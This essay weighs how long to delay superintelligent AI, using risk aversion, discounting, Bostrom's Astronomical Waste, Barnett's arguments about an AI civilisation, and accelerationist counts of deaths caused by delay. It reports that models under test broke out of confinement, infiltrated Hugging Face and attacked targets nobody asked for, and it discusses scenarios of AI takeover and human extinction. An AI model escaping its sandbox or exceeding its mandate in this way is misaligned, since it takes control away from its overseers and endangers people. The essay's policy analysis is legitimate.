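# Risk tolerance, time preference and the conflict over how cautious to be with advanced AI

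## Why shared fear of extinction does not settle how cautious to be

Superintelligent AI, which nobody has built yet, would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Many researchers think it could escape human control and kill everyone, and many also think that, if it went well, it could cure most diseases and perhaps reverse ageing. Some people have called for a pause to give safety research more time. Others reply that a pause would also delay the cures, and that people would die waiting for them. How long a pause is justified depends on the facts, on how a person feels about risk (risk tolerance), on how much less they care about a benefit that comes later (time preference), and on whose lives are counted.

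Two people who both want humanity to survive can have very different personal stakes in delaying AI. Suppose one is a healthy 25-year-old woman and the other is a man with a year to live. Their government proposes delaying superintelligent AI for five years, and the extra safety work would cut the chance that it kills everyone from 20% to 10%. Both believe these figures, and both expect cures to follow soon after AI arrives safely. The plan would halve the woman's risk of being killed by AI, and she would give up very little in return. The man would lose a good chance of a cure and be left with almost none. He may still vote for the plan out of love for his children or concern for everyone else, but he would be sacrificing far more than she would.

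### One date for everyone

Economists would call the survival of humanity a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual definition, which is that one person's enjoyment of the good takes nothing away from anyone else's, and nobody can exclude anyone from it. National defence is the textbook case. People differ in how much military protection they want and how much air pollution they can tolerate, but they all get the same level of defence and clean air, and none can opt out.

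Advanced AI has the same structure. Launch, when superintelligent AI goes into wide use, happens on the same date and carries the same level of danger for everyone. Delay is how long people postpone launch to make it safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which models the best launch date for people alive today, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) grants that real deployment may be gradual but treats it as a single event for simplicity. He compares launch to bypass surgery: the operation might kill a heart patient, but the disease will kill him without it. A heart patient can choose his own date, but an AI launch is like operating on a whole ward at once, including patients who could comfortably wait ten years for a better surgeon and others who would die within the week without surgery.

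How the burden of protection is shared is a separate matter. An army is paid for with money, so a government that knew how much each citizen benefited could tax them accordingly (economists call these Lindahl taxes). A delay takes years of life instead, mostly from people close to death, who also benefit least from a safer launch because few of them will live to see it.

Rival costs of caution fall on some people while others gain the added safety, so sparing one group burdens another. If launch comes early enough to help the man, the woman runs a 20% risk instead of a 10% one for the sake of cures she does not need yet. Econlib's encyclopedia article *Public Goods* uses the term "forced riders" for people whom a government compels to support projects they do not want. The man becomes a forced rider if launch is delayed, and the woman becomes one if it comes early.

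### The basic terms

A person's mortality hazard is their yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes. Bostrom puts it at 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries. At 0.07%, the woman has a 99.65% chance of living through a five-year delay. If the hazard is constant, it equals one divided by remaining life expectancy, so the average person alive, with about 40 years left, would have a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Real hazards start low and climb with age, so assuming a constant one overstates how many people die in the first few years of a wait. By the same rule, the man's hazard is 1 per year, which means 63% of people in his position die within the first year and only 0.7%, or e^−5, are still alive after five.

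The catastrophe probability, often called p(doom), is the chance that a launch at a given date kills everyone. It is closer to an opinion than to a measurement. In an older survey of AI researchers, half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told the magazine he had declined to take part because many of the questions came from an existential-risk perspective.

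The rate of safety progress is the fraction by which a year of further safety work lowers the catastrophe probability. At 13% a year, a danger of 20% falls to 17.4% after one year and to about 10% after five, which is the plan that the government offered. If launch could happen today, the arithmetic for the two people would look like this:

| | Launch now | Launch in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch goes well | 80% | 90% |
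| The woman lives to see it go well | 80% | 89.7% |
| The man lives to see it go well | 80% | 0.6% |

The break-even risk reduction is the fall in catastrophe probability at which a delay saves as many expected lives as it loses. One can calculate it for a whole population or for a single person. For the woman it is about 0.3 of a percentage point, so a five-year delay is worthwhile for her even if it only lowers the danger from 20% to 19.7%. No reduction is large enough for the man, because even if five years of work removed the danger completely, he would have a 0.7% chance of being alive at the end of it, compared with an 80% chance of surviving without the delay.

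Risk aversion means preferring a safer prospect to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average outcome. Bostrom's example is a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately. Someone with 40 years left averages 40 years whether they flip or not, but Bostrom expects that few people would accept the gamble, and that they might refuse even if offered an extra year or $10,000. Economic models express this through the curvature of a utility function. A common one values L years of life at L^(1−γ), where γ is zero for someone who values every year equally and higher for someone more risk-averse. Bostrom uses γ = 0.26, a typical value from health economics. A life twice as long is then worth about 1.67 times as much, and the person would flip only if the chance of heads were at least 60%.

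Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. At a rate of 3% a year, a healthy year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a healthy year today. A man who spends his savings because he may be dead next year is allowing for his risk of dying, and may have no pure time preference. Impatience can favor launching AI later or sooner, depending on when the benefits would arrive. If AI mainly offers extra centuries at the far end of life, discounting reduces the value of those years but hardly changes the weight of the immediate risk of death, which is a reason to wait. If AI offers a much better life straight away, impatience is a reason to launch sooner.

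So far the count has included only people who already exist. That is nearly right on the person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also includes people whose existence depends on our choice. If a delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, it saves 80 million expected lives among the roughly 8 billion people alive now. If survival would lead to another 100 billion births, the delay adds a billion expected lives on the impersonal view. The same number of people die during the wait on either view, so long delays are much easier to justify on the impersonal view. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists among the book's points that the person-affecting view favors haste, because people alive now risk dying within the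 century and advanced technology might save them.

Prioritarian weighting gives a benefit more weight when it goes to someone who is worse off. If a planner gives the sick man a weight of two, half a year of extra life for him counts as much as a full year for the woman.

### Beliefs, attitudes and circumstances

People who want different delays may differ in their beliefs, their attitudes or their circumstances, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

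Beliefs about how dangerous AI is, how much a delay helps and how soon the benefits arrive can each reverse a person's answer. If the woman thinks safety work lowers the danger by only a thousandth of its level each year, five years of work take it from 20% to 19.9%. That is less than the reduction she needs to break even, so she has no selfish reason to wait. If the man thinks cures would take ten years after launch to reach patients, he expects to die with or without the delay, so he loses nothing by waiting.

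Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how cautious to be if their attitudes to risk or time differ. Evidence does not correct these attitudes, because a person who refuses the coin flip has made no mistake. Personal circumstances, meaning age, health and wealth, determine how likely someone is to die in a given year and how much they have to lose. Bostrom argues that people with a poor quality of life could rationally accept more danger than people who already live well, for a chance at something better.

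Public disagreements about AI seem to come mostly from differing beliefs rather than differing values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a set of language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and premises. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for where the reasoning diverged. Among the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved, 40.1% were about what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about present facts and only 11.1% were about values. Their example is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks that others exaggerate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence in the long run. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance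 gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether humanity could recover from a failure.

Values may still matter a great deal to how long a delay people favor. The guests are a narrow group, and the method captures only the reasons they gave or implied. More importantly, the conclusions that Koçak and colleagues compared are mostly about whether AI will be catastrophic, which is largely a question of belief. People have to agree roughly on the danger before they can disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. The comparison of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio is closer to that situation. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, and they differ partly on whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action on behalf of the people it harms.

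People's beliefs about risk can also be mistaken for their attitudes. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. As *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises the mechanism, a higher existential risk raises the rate at which individuals discount the future, so they invest less in reducing the risk. Someone who believes the world has a 2% chance of ending each year will plan much like someone whose rate of pure time preference is two percentage points higher, so his pessimism about survival makes him look short-sighted.

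People's circumstances do not dictate how cautious they want to be. Bostrom notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a later launch than self-interest alone would suggest. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter argued that ordinary people want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and that counting life-years misses both. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, writes that he is 58 and fears that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he is 65. He has fewer years of life to gain from a long delay than a 25-year-old has, yet he finds the case for acceleration, which he takes Bostrom to be making, "abhorrent".

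### Survival as a common goal for AI systems

People who share a goal can still disagree about how much to give up for it, and this matters for a proposal about AI systems that serve many people at once. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask what it could mean for a system to be "aligned" when its users have diverse values. They leave that question open but observe "a great deal of agreement among people" that a world in which humans cannot survive would be a bad outcome, and they suggest that people may find it easier to agree on what counts as misaligned. This suggestion becomes stronger as the number of users grows, because *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as more of them have a say, and survival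 is one of the few things likely to remain in that overlap.

Shared fear of extinction supports every safety measure that causes no delay and sacrifices no benefits, since hardly anyone has a reason to prefer a more dangerous launch on the same date. But when making AI safer would take years, people who share that fear can still disagree about whether to wait.

The 25-year-old and the dying man can rank the possible outcomes in exactly the same order. The best is that AI arrives safely and they live to see it, the next is that humanity survives but they do not, and the worst is that everyone dies. If the best outcome has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, the man's choice depends on the value he gives the middle one. At 0.95, he should accept the five-year plan, which gives him that middle outcome with a probability of about 90%. At 0.8, he should want launch now. His preference should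 switch at about 0.89. He could hold either value and sincerely dread extinction, and no one can tell which he holds from the ranking he shares with the woman. She should want the delay whatever value she chooses, because she will almost certainly be alive at the end of it.

Making survival a system's overriding goal would not be neutral between people who want to launch advanced AI sooner and people who want to wait longer. Such a system would favour waiting for as long as waiting made launch any safer, so its choice would always match what the more cautious group wants.

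Critch and Krueger recognise that groups differ in the risks they would impose on everybody. They propose that several groups govern a system together, so that each restrains the others' peculiar gambles while they can still jointly take "broadly agreeable risks". This suits gambles that serve one faction's political agenda better than it suits a dying man who wants an early launch. A committee of healthy people could easily take his wish for a peculiar gamble, although waiting is not safe for him either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends that AI systems follow norms negotiated by the affected parties, with room for divergent interests as well as collective safety. To set a launch date, the parties would have to agree how many percentage points of danger to accept for each year of waiting avoided, and the man would probably die before they revised that figure.

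## Future generations and the case for very long delays

The 25-year-old woman can accept a five-year delay because she will almost certainly outlive it. People who do not exist yet can accept a much longer one. If humanity survives, its descendants might live for a billion years, and they would lose only a ten-millionth of that time if the launch came a century late, but all of it if the launch killed everyone. Future generations are therefore the most patient party to the conflict. They are also the only party that cannot speak, so living people have to decide what they would want and how much weight to give it.

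It is hard to say who future generations will be, because a five-year delay would change who meets whom and when couples conceive, and so which people are born. Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that, for this reason, our actions typically leave no particular future person better or worse off. The case on behalf of future generations therefore has to be impersonal, based on how many good lives there will be.

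### What a late start costs

*Astronomical Waste* begins with an apparent argument for hurrying. Stars give off energy whether or not anybody uses it, and a civilisation that had spread through space could use it to support an enormous number of people. For each year that settlement is delayed, that energy is wasted and the people it could have supported never live.

To estimate the loss, Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated people and the whole supercluster 10^38. If each person lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives, which he puts at about 10^29 a second. His more conservative estimate assumes ordinary human bodies, with ten billion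 people around each star and 10^23 in all, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should focus on reducing the risk of extinction rather than on settling space sooner, even though by their reasoning settling it one second earlier might do more good than almost any charity. A delay takes away only the first part of a very long future, while extinction takes away all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades, so even a slight change in the chance of ever settling space matters more than the date. He says that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Later writers have mostly stopped worrying about delay but still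 worry about failure. According to a reference entry also called *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase typically mean the loss from failed expansion, although Bostrom's title refers to the loss from delay.

### The ten-million-year figure

Bostrom does not show how he derived the figure, but it follows from simple assumptions. Suppose that a civilisation that survives launch will last until a fixed date, T years from now, and that each of its years is equally valuable. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if launch happens today.

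1. Launching today gives an average of (1 − p) × T years of civilisation.
2. Waiting D years, and lowering the danger by one percentage point, gives (1 − p + 0.01) × (T − D).
3. These are equal when D = 0.01 × T ÷ (1 − p + 0.01).

With T at one billion years, the numerator of that fraction is ten million. The denominator is never more than 1, so the break-even delay is at least ten million years, and at a danger of 20% it is 12.3 million years. The number of people alive in each century appears on both sides and cancels out. The break-even delay therefore depends on how long the future lasts, and is the same whether the supercluster holds 10^38 simulated people or 10^23 ordinary ones.

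By the same formula, the government's plan to cut the danger from 20% to 10% would be worth a delay of 111 million years. A five-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the danger by only 0.0000004 of a percentage point, whereas the woman, for her own sake, needed a reduction of 0.3 of a percentage point.

Nobody is proposing to wait millions of years, and even a planner who cared only about the total would not want to. If safety work lowers the danger by 13% a year, as in the government's plan, each extra year removes less danger than the one before. A planner who valued every future year equally would stop waiting when another year removed less than about one chance in a billion, which happens after roughly 123 years. By then almost everyone now alive would have died, unless medicine had defeated ageing without superintelligent AI. A launch that late would be no better than no launch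 for either the woman or the dying man.

This calculation leaves out other dangers that could arise during the wait. *Superintelligence 27* reports an objection by Kenzi Amodei to Bostrom's judgement that these dangers are small next to AI. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and see no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, which suggests that something usually stops civilisations before they spread. AI is a poor explanation, because an AI that had wiped out its makers could spread just as visibly. If the obstacle is still ahead of us, we could meet it during a long wait.

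The calculation also assumes that people who had waited ten million years would build a future as good as the one we might build now. Ten million years ago our ancestors were apes. Anyone who worries that AI will not share human values also has reason to wonder whether such distant descendants would share them. The problem is much smaller for a delay of a century.

### When only existing people count

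On a person-affecting view, lives that never begin do not count. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, if nobody then alive had a real chance of living to see space settled, each of the world's six billion people would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He compares that loss to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but not more important than everything else.

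The stakes are higher if some people now alive might survive that long because AI or medicine has stopped ageing. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. He doubted that vast wealth alone would do much for them, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But extra centuries of healthy life, with greater mental powers, might not become less valuable as a person gained more of them. People now alive could miss out on those centuries by dying in a catastrophe, or by dying of old age before ageing is cured. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance speed against safety, while a utilitarian who counts all possible people should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

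His 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the same distinction. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of the relevant chapter, faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad on the impersonal view because it brings AI sooner, lets people build it by brute force with less understanding, and helps small projects that may be less careful. The summary adds its own qualification to the person-affecting case for haste, which is that people who hold that view should become wary of catastrophe again once other technologies offer a modest chance of greatly extended life. If the woman expected ordinary medicine to give her several more centuries, she would have less to gain from a dangerous launch and more to lose.

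Häggström calls the focus on living people in Bostrom's 2026 paper "very uncharacteristic" of a philosopher whose earlier work stressed the well-being of people in the far future. But Bostrom still repeats his earlier result in a note, which says that very long delays can in theory be best from an impersonal standpoint. In a preface, he says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it for future work that "might never get done".

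### Would an AI civilisation count?

Matthew Barnett, who has little sympathy for proposals to pause AI, challenges the case for delay on its own impersonal terms. Bostrom's calculation treats extinction as the loss of the entire future, which is right for a giant asteroid that would leave nobody to settle the stars. Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that an AI that wiped out humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. The choice is then between a human civilisation and an AI one, and a utilitarian who gives equal weight to all conscious beings cannot assume that the human one is better.

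Barnett gives several reasons why an AI civilisation might contain a great deal of value. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it may arise readily in complex minds. Most theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and AIs could process information in the same way as animals. AIs that learn from human writing would probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable. Even odd goals could satisfy those who pursue them, and Barnett sees little moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip. Humans are also not especially devoted to filling the universe with happy beings, since few are utilitarians and many would rather preserve wild land than cover it with data centres full of conscious AIs.

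If Barnett is right, the clearest loss in an AI takeover is the lives of the people it kills. He thinks that would be terrible, but not far worse than the same billions dying of old age over several decades, as they will without life extension. A long delay would do little for those people, many of whom would die waiting. He thinks supporters of such a delay must care about the survival of the species over and above the lives of its members, a view he calls "human species preservationism". Its adherents would postpone a cure for ageing by 100 years, and accept billions of early deaths, to make extinction one percentage point less likely. Barnett rejects this as discrimination by species.

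Some of Bostrom's own premises support his position. *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential risk as one that could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and an AI civilisation would arguably qualify as such life. The estimate of 10^38 lives includes only simulated people, so anyone who relies on it already accepts that minds in computers count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a classification of the ways AI might cause disaster, states the disputed premise explicitly. It treats human extinction as existential on the assumption that extinction would also end humanity's prospects, and acknowledges that some analyses include civilisations continued by other successors.

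Still, the claim that AIs would be conscious and reasonably happy is not enough to support Barnett's argument. Suppose an AI civilisation is worth a fraction f of a human one. A catastrophe then destroys only 1 − f of the future's value, and the delay worth accepting to reduce the risk by one percentage point shrinks to about 0.01 × (1 − f) × T. If f is 0.9, the acceptable delay is still about a million years. The 100-year delay in his example is worthwhile unless an AI civilisation would be worth at least 99.999% as much as a human one. If it would be worth more than a human one, no delay is justified on these grounds. Barnett holds that nobody knows which would be better, and in that case the calculation gives no stable answer.

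Barnett's critics see reasons to expect the AI civilisation to be worse. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who suggests that people who imagine AIs as humanity's children could as accurately imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one critic argued that nearly all the value in the future will come from beings who deliberately try to create it. The critic added that even if two civilisations both tried to produce good experiences, they might, by the standards of either, differ a hundredfold in how much good they got from the same computing power. The critic expected thoughtful humans to reach similar values after long reflection, and AIs to agree with them less, because training may leave AIs with messy and specific goals. Barnett replied that an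 AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much well-being as one that an altruist creates to be happy. The critic answered that selfish beings have little reason to create many others, so there would be far fewer happy beings.

Another commenter proposed a toy model in which humans and AIs each hold a random selection from a million possible value systems. The human selection must include the commenter's own utilitarian values, because the commenter is human. If each group holds a thousand value systems, the chance that the AIs share those values is one in a thousand. But the model counts only exact matches, and an AI with slightly different values might still create a great many happy beings.

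The best reply, to my mind's eye of a cautious planner, is that only one of the two mistakes is reversible.

Humans who stay in control can study which minds are conscious and later create the AIs they judge worthwhile, or hand the future over to them. Once humanity is extinct, nobody can make the opposite choice. The first critic briefly mentions this advantage of staying in control. It matters most when nobody knows whether f is above or below 1, because that uncertainty is a reason to wait and find out. It matters less if Barnett is right that most people care little about creating happy beings, since they might never use the option.

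Other people would reject the demand for impartiality. They want human descendants who would inherit our languages, families and unfinished projects, and they would not accept an equally happy AI civilisation as a substitute. Barnett calls this speciesist, yet he also finds it compelling to give priority to people who are alive now, which is also partial. If people may care specially about the living, it is not obvious why that care may not extend to the grandchildren of the living. But such attachments rarely grow in proportion to numbers. Someone who wants humanity to continue need not want it a billion times more because it could be a billion times larger, so this attachment is a reason to avoid extinction but does not support a delay of ten million years.

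### Discounting future lives

All these calculations give a good life the same value regardless of when someone lives it. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject time discounting of moral goods, and says that some discounting would not change his conclusion that the waste is enormous. The ten-million-year figure is much more sensitive to discounting.

At a yearly discount rate r, a delay of D years divides the value of the whole future by (1 + r)^D, however large that future is. If the delay cuts the danger from 20% to 19%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 81%, so the longest acceptable delay satisfies (1 + r)^D = 81/80. The table gives that delay for several rates, and the best launch date if safety work lowers an initial danger of 20% by 13% a year.

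| Yearly discount rate | Longest delay worth one percentage point | Best delay at 13% safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 million years | 123 years |
| 0.0001% | 12,400 years | 73 years |
| 0.01% | 124 years | 40 years |
| 0.1% | 12 years | 24 years |
| 1% | 15 months | 8 years |
| 3% | 5 months | 1 year |

A planner who discounted at 3% would turn down the government's five-year plan, because raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% does not make up for a 14% loss in the value of everything that follows. That planner would be less patient than the 25-year-old woman. Even at a 1% discount rate, 10^38 lives lived 10,000 years from now would together count for less than a hundred-thousandth of one life today.

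The case against discounting people's welfare because they are born later is that a person's date of birth seems no better a reason to ignore their welfare than their place of birth. Somebody in the year 1026 who discounted at 1% a year would have valued one life in their own time above 20,000 lives today. People may be as impatient as they like about their own pleasures, but discounting the welfare of those born later means deciding that other people matter less. Discounting for the chance that those people never exist is a separate matter, since it rests on a forecast.

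Defenders of discounting can object that if every future life counts fully, almost any sacrifice by the living is justified, including a 123-year wait that none of them would survive. Bostrom also concedes that utilitarians may have to compromise on discounting if our actions could affect an infinite number of people, because infinite totals are hard to compare.

Discounting is a clumsy way to protect the living from excessive demands. It would also reduce what we owe to people a thousand years from now even when protecting them requires almost no sacrifice from us, such as when we choose where to bury nuclear waste. A direct limit on how much anyone may ask of the living would address the complaint while still letting a person born in 3026 count as much as one born today. A limit that forbade delays longer than most living people could survive would rule out the 123-year wait but permit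 the five-year plan, which the dying man has almost no chance of surviving.

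## Accelerationists and the lives lost to delay

Most people alive today could wait five years for a safer launch, but the dying man could not. Accelerationists, who want society to develop technology faster, point out that a great many people are in his position. Their argument against slowing AI goes like this:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age.
2. Advanced AI would prevent many of those deaths.
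3. If launch comes a day later, so do the cures, and people die whom AI would have saved.
4. So whoever delays advanced AI bears a cost in lives.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is a forecast, and the third follows from it if cures are delayed by as much as the launch. The conclusion combines a calculation with a moral accusation, and a person can accept the calculation while rejecting the accusation. Some people who want AI to slow down accept that waiting does harm. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, he wrote that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). He added that building it too fast is reckless.

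### Andreessen's manifesto

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) stated this conclusion most harshly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He argued that medicine is in the stone age compared with what human and machine intelligence could achieve together, and that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. The passage gives no numbers and does not mention people whom AI might kill.

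Andreessen's reason for the omission appears in an essay he had published earlier that year through a16z, the investment firm he co-founded. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, he wrote, and because it is not alive, it has no goals and will no more come to life than a toaster will. If he is right, the probability of catastrophe is zero and delay cannot lower it, so a pause that led to even one death would not be justified.

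Andreessen's argument therefore depends on that zero, and his reason for it is weak, because a program does not have to be alive to do damage its owners never wanted. ETV Bharat reports that in the summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their confined environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Amodei described them as attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Andreessen had asked those who fear AI for a testable hypothesis, and this incident was at least a small test. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that software stays under its owners' control because it is only software, though it is far from proof that AI could kill everyone.

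Within a day of the manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. The first question matters because a pause on the most powerful general systems might leave medical AI alone, in which case fewer lives would be lost to delay. The second points to deaths that Andreessen's argument leaves out.

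Andreessen has kept making the case for AI since then. On the first day of 2026, his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation about the essay. In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI is a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, an image he had used in the manifesto. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile of him, complains that he then gave no example of how this would make anything better for anyone. A month later, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he told the writer Michael Malice that many common fears about technology rest on a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. His views carry political weight, since his firm and its two founders are the largest disclosed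 donors of the current US election cycle, at more than $115 million, according to New York Times figures cited by Spider's Web.

### Counting the deaths

Matthew Barnett, whose objection to *Astronomical Waste* concerned the value of an AI civilisation, makes a more careful version of the argument. In an online exchange, he put the chance that AI will kill him in the next 20 years at roughly 4%. He also says he would not accelerate AI recklessly, or if doing so dramatically increased the danger. He claims that, among people alive today, a pause would probably lead to more deaths than it prevented.

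About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Each percentage point of probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone adds 82 million expected deaths. If AI would end all ordinary deaths, a one-year delay would save as many expected lives as it loses when it lowers that probability by about 0.75 of a percentage point.

That figure is slightly too high, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the danger is 20%, an earlier launch would have saved only 80% of them, and the break-even risk reduction falls to about 0.6 points. The government's five-year plan would have to reduce the risk by about 3.1 points to break even, and it reduces it by ten. An immediate launch would leave 6.56 billion people alive on average, while the plan would leave 7.1 billion, even after 310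 million deaths during the wait.

The calculation holds even if AI does not cure everything at launch. If cures spread slowly and deaths decline over 20 years, a one-year delay postpones the whole decline by a year, and the total extra deaths still equal the number AI would eventually prevent each year. But the slower the decline, the fewer of those deaths are among people alive today, because more are among people not yet born.

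The break-even figure also shrinks in proportion to the share of deaths that AI could prevent:

| Deaths that AI would end | Lives lost per year of delay | Break-even risk reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 62 million | 0.75 |
| Half | 31 million | 0.38 |
| A tenth | 6.2 million | 0.08 |
| Road deaths only | about 1.2 million | 0.015 |

The last row covers safer driving, the most ordinary of Andreessen's examples. If that were AI's only benefit, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it removed only about a 1-in-7,000 chance of AI killing everyone. To get near 0.75, accelerationists need AI to cure heart disease, cancer and ageing, and there are reasons to doubt that it would do so quickly.

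A count of the lives lost to delay should include only deaths that the delayed AI would have prevented. If governments paused the most general systems but let laboratories keep using narrower ones to design drugs, the count would exclude deaths that the narrower systems could prevent. One of Barnett's critics expected that there were better policies than a full pause that would keep many of its benefits while still allowing much better biological research. Exempting narrower systems would save fewer people if only superintelligence could solve ageing.

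### A decade's delay

Barnett made his most detailed estimate in reply to the same critic, who had once written that even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe was enough to make preventing it a priority. Barnett assumed a 2% chance of catastrophe and supposed that a ten-year pause would halve it, which he considered optimistic. About 63 million people die each year now, and he expected the number to reach 74 million by 2035 as the world's population grows and ages. Taking an average of 68 million, he concluded that the pause would result in 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of humanity, while reducing the risk by one percentage point. By his account, even a two-year pause that halved the risk would cause more deaths than it could be expected to prevent.

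Elsewhere he wrote that setting medicine back by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of "around a billion people alive today". That is about 60% more than the 620 million that the daily figure gives for ten years, and well above his own figure of 680 million. Reaching a billion would take an average of 100 million deaths a year, which might happen in a decade much later in the century, when there will be more old people, but not in one that began now. Under the simple rule, using a billion deaths instead of 620 million raises the break-even risk reduction for a ten-year delay from about 7.6 percentage points to about 12.

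Even the lower figure would rule out the ten-year pause in Barnett's example. If the probability of catastrophe is 2%, a delay of more than about two and a half years would lose more lives than it saved, even if it made AI perfectly safe. At 4%, the limit is a little over five years. People who believe the danger is this small can oppose a long pause without being callous, if they count only people alive today and expect AI to end nearly all ordinary deaths.

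The critic agreed that if future lives counted for nothing, a year's pause that lowered the danger by less than about one percentage point would be bad on utilitarian grounds. But the critic expected a year's pause to lower it by notably more than that, and described the 1% figure as a deliberately cautious minimum, not an estimate. So the two roughly agreed on how much a pause would have to reduce the danger to be worthwhile, but disagreed about how dangerous AI is and how much a year of waiting would help.

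### How much safety a pause would buy

Another critic objected that Barnett was imagining a pause that would take decades and make only a tiny difference, which nobody who favours a pause expects. The critic argued that a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years or less, used for safety work, was feasible and could cut the danger by about half, because it would massively increase the total amount of safety research. Timing matters because researchers can learn more from systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones than from much weaker earlier ones.

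Barnett replied that their main disagreement was probably factual. He doubted that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce the danger by more than a tiny amount, though he admitted he had said little to justify this. In other exchanges, he has argued that people might not use the extra time well, and might use it to make AI serve existing interests and prejudices. He has also argued that a government enforcing a pause would need new powers of surveillance and coercion, which he thinks would be far more burdensome than controls on nuclear weapons. He concedes that a short pause of known length, with a guaranteed way to improve AI and no other drawbacks, might do some good. He would prefer to offer AIs legal rights and a peaceful place in society, while restraining any human or AI that threatens violence.

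His worry about coercion is a reason to expect other harms from a pause, but it doesn't settle whether safety research works. Whether a delay saves lives depends on how fast that research reduces the danger. Suppose again that AI would end all ordinary deaths. At a danger of 20%, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if safety work removes more than about 3% of the danger in that year. At Barnett's 4%, it would have to remove about 18%. At the rate assumed in the government's plan, 13% a year, a planner who wanted to maximise the number of survivors would wait about ten years if the danger were 20%, and not at all if it were 4%.

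Nobody has measured the rate, and the critic's estimate of one half is as much a guess as Barnett's "tiny". The guess about the starting danger affects the case for a pause at least as much. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone can support a pause while being quite pessimistic about safety research, but someone who agrees with Barnett about the starting danger would have to be very optimistic about that research to support one.

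### How much danger a year is worth

Barnett and the critic who proposed the five-year pause also disagreed about values, so the critic would have favoured a pause at a much lower level of risk than Barnett would. The break-even calculation counts every death equally, but there are other ways to weigh a year's delay against a chance of catastrophe. The critic would accept about 0.1 percentage points of risk to avoid a year's delay, and thought this was close to the common-sense view. Barnett thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1 point. A third participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept even 0.1 points, and guessed that society would endorse about 0.01.

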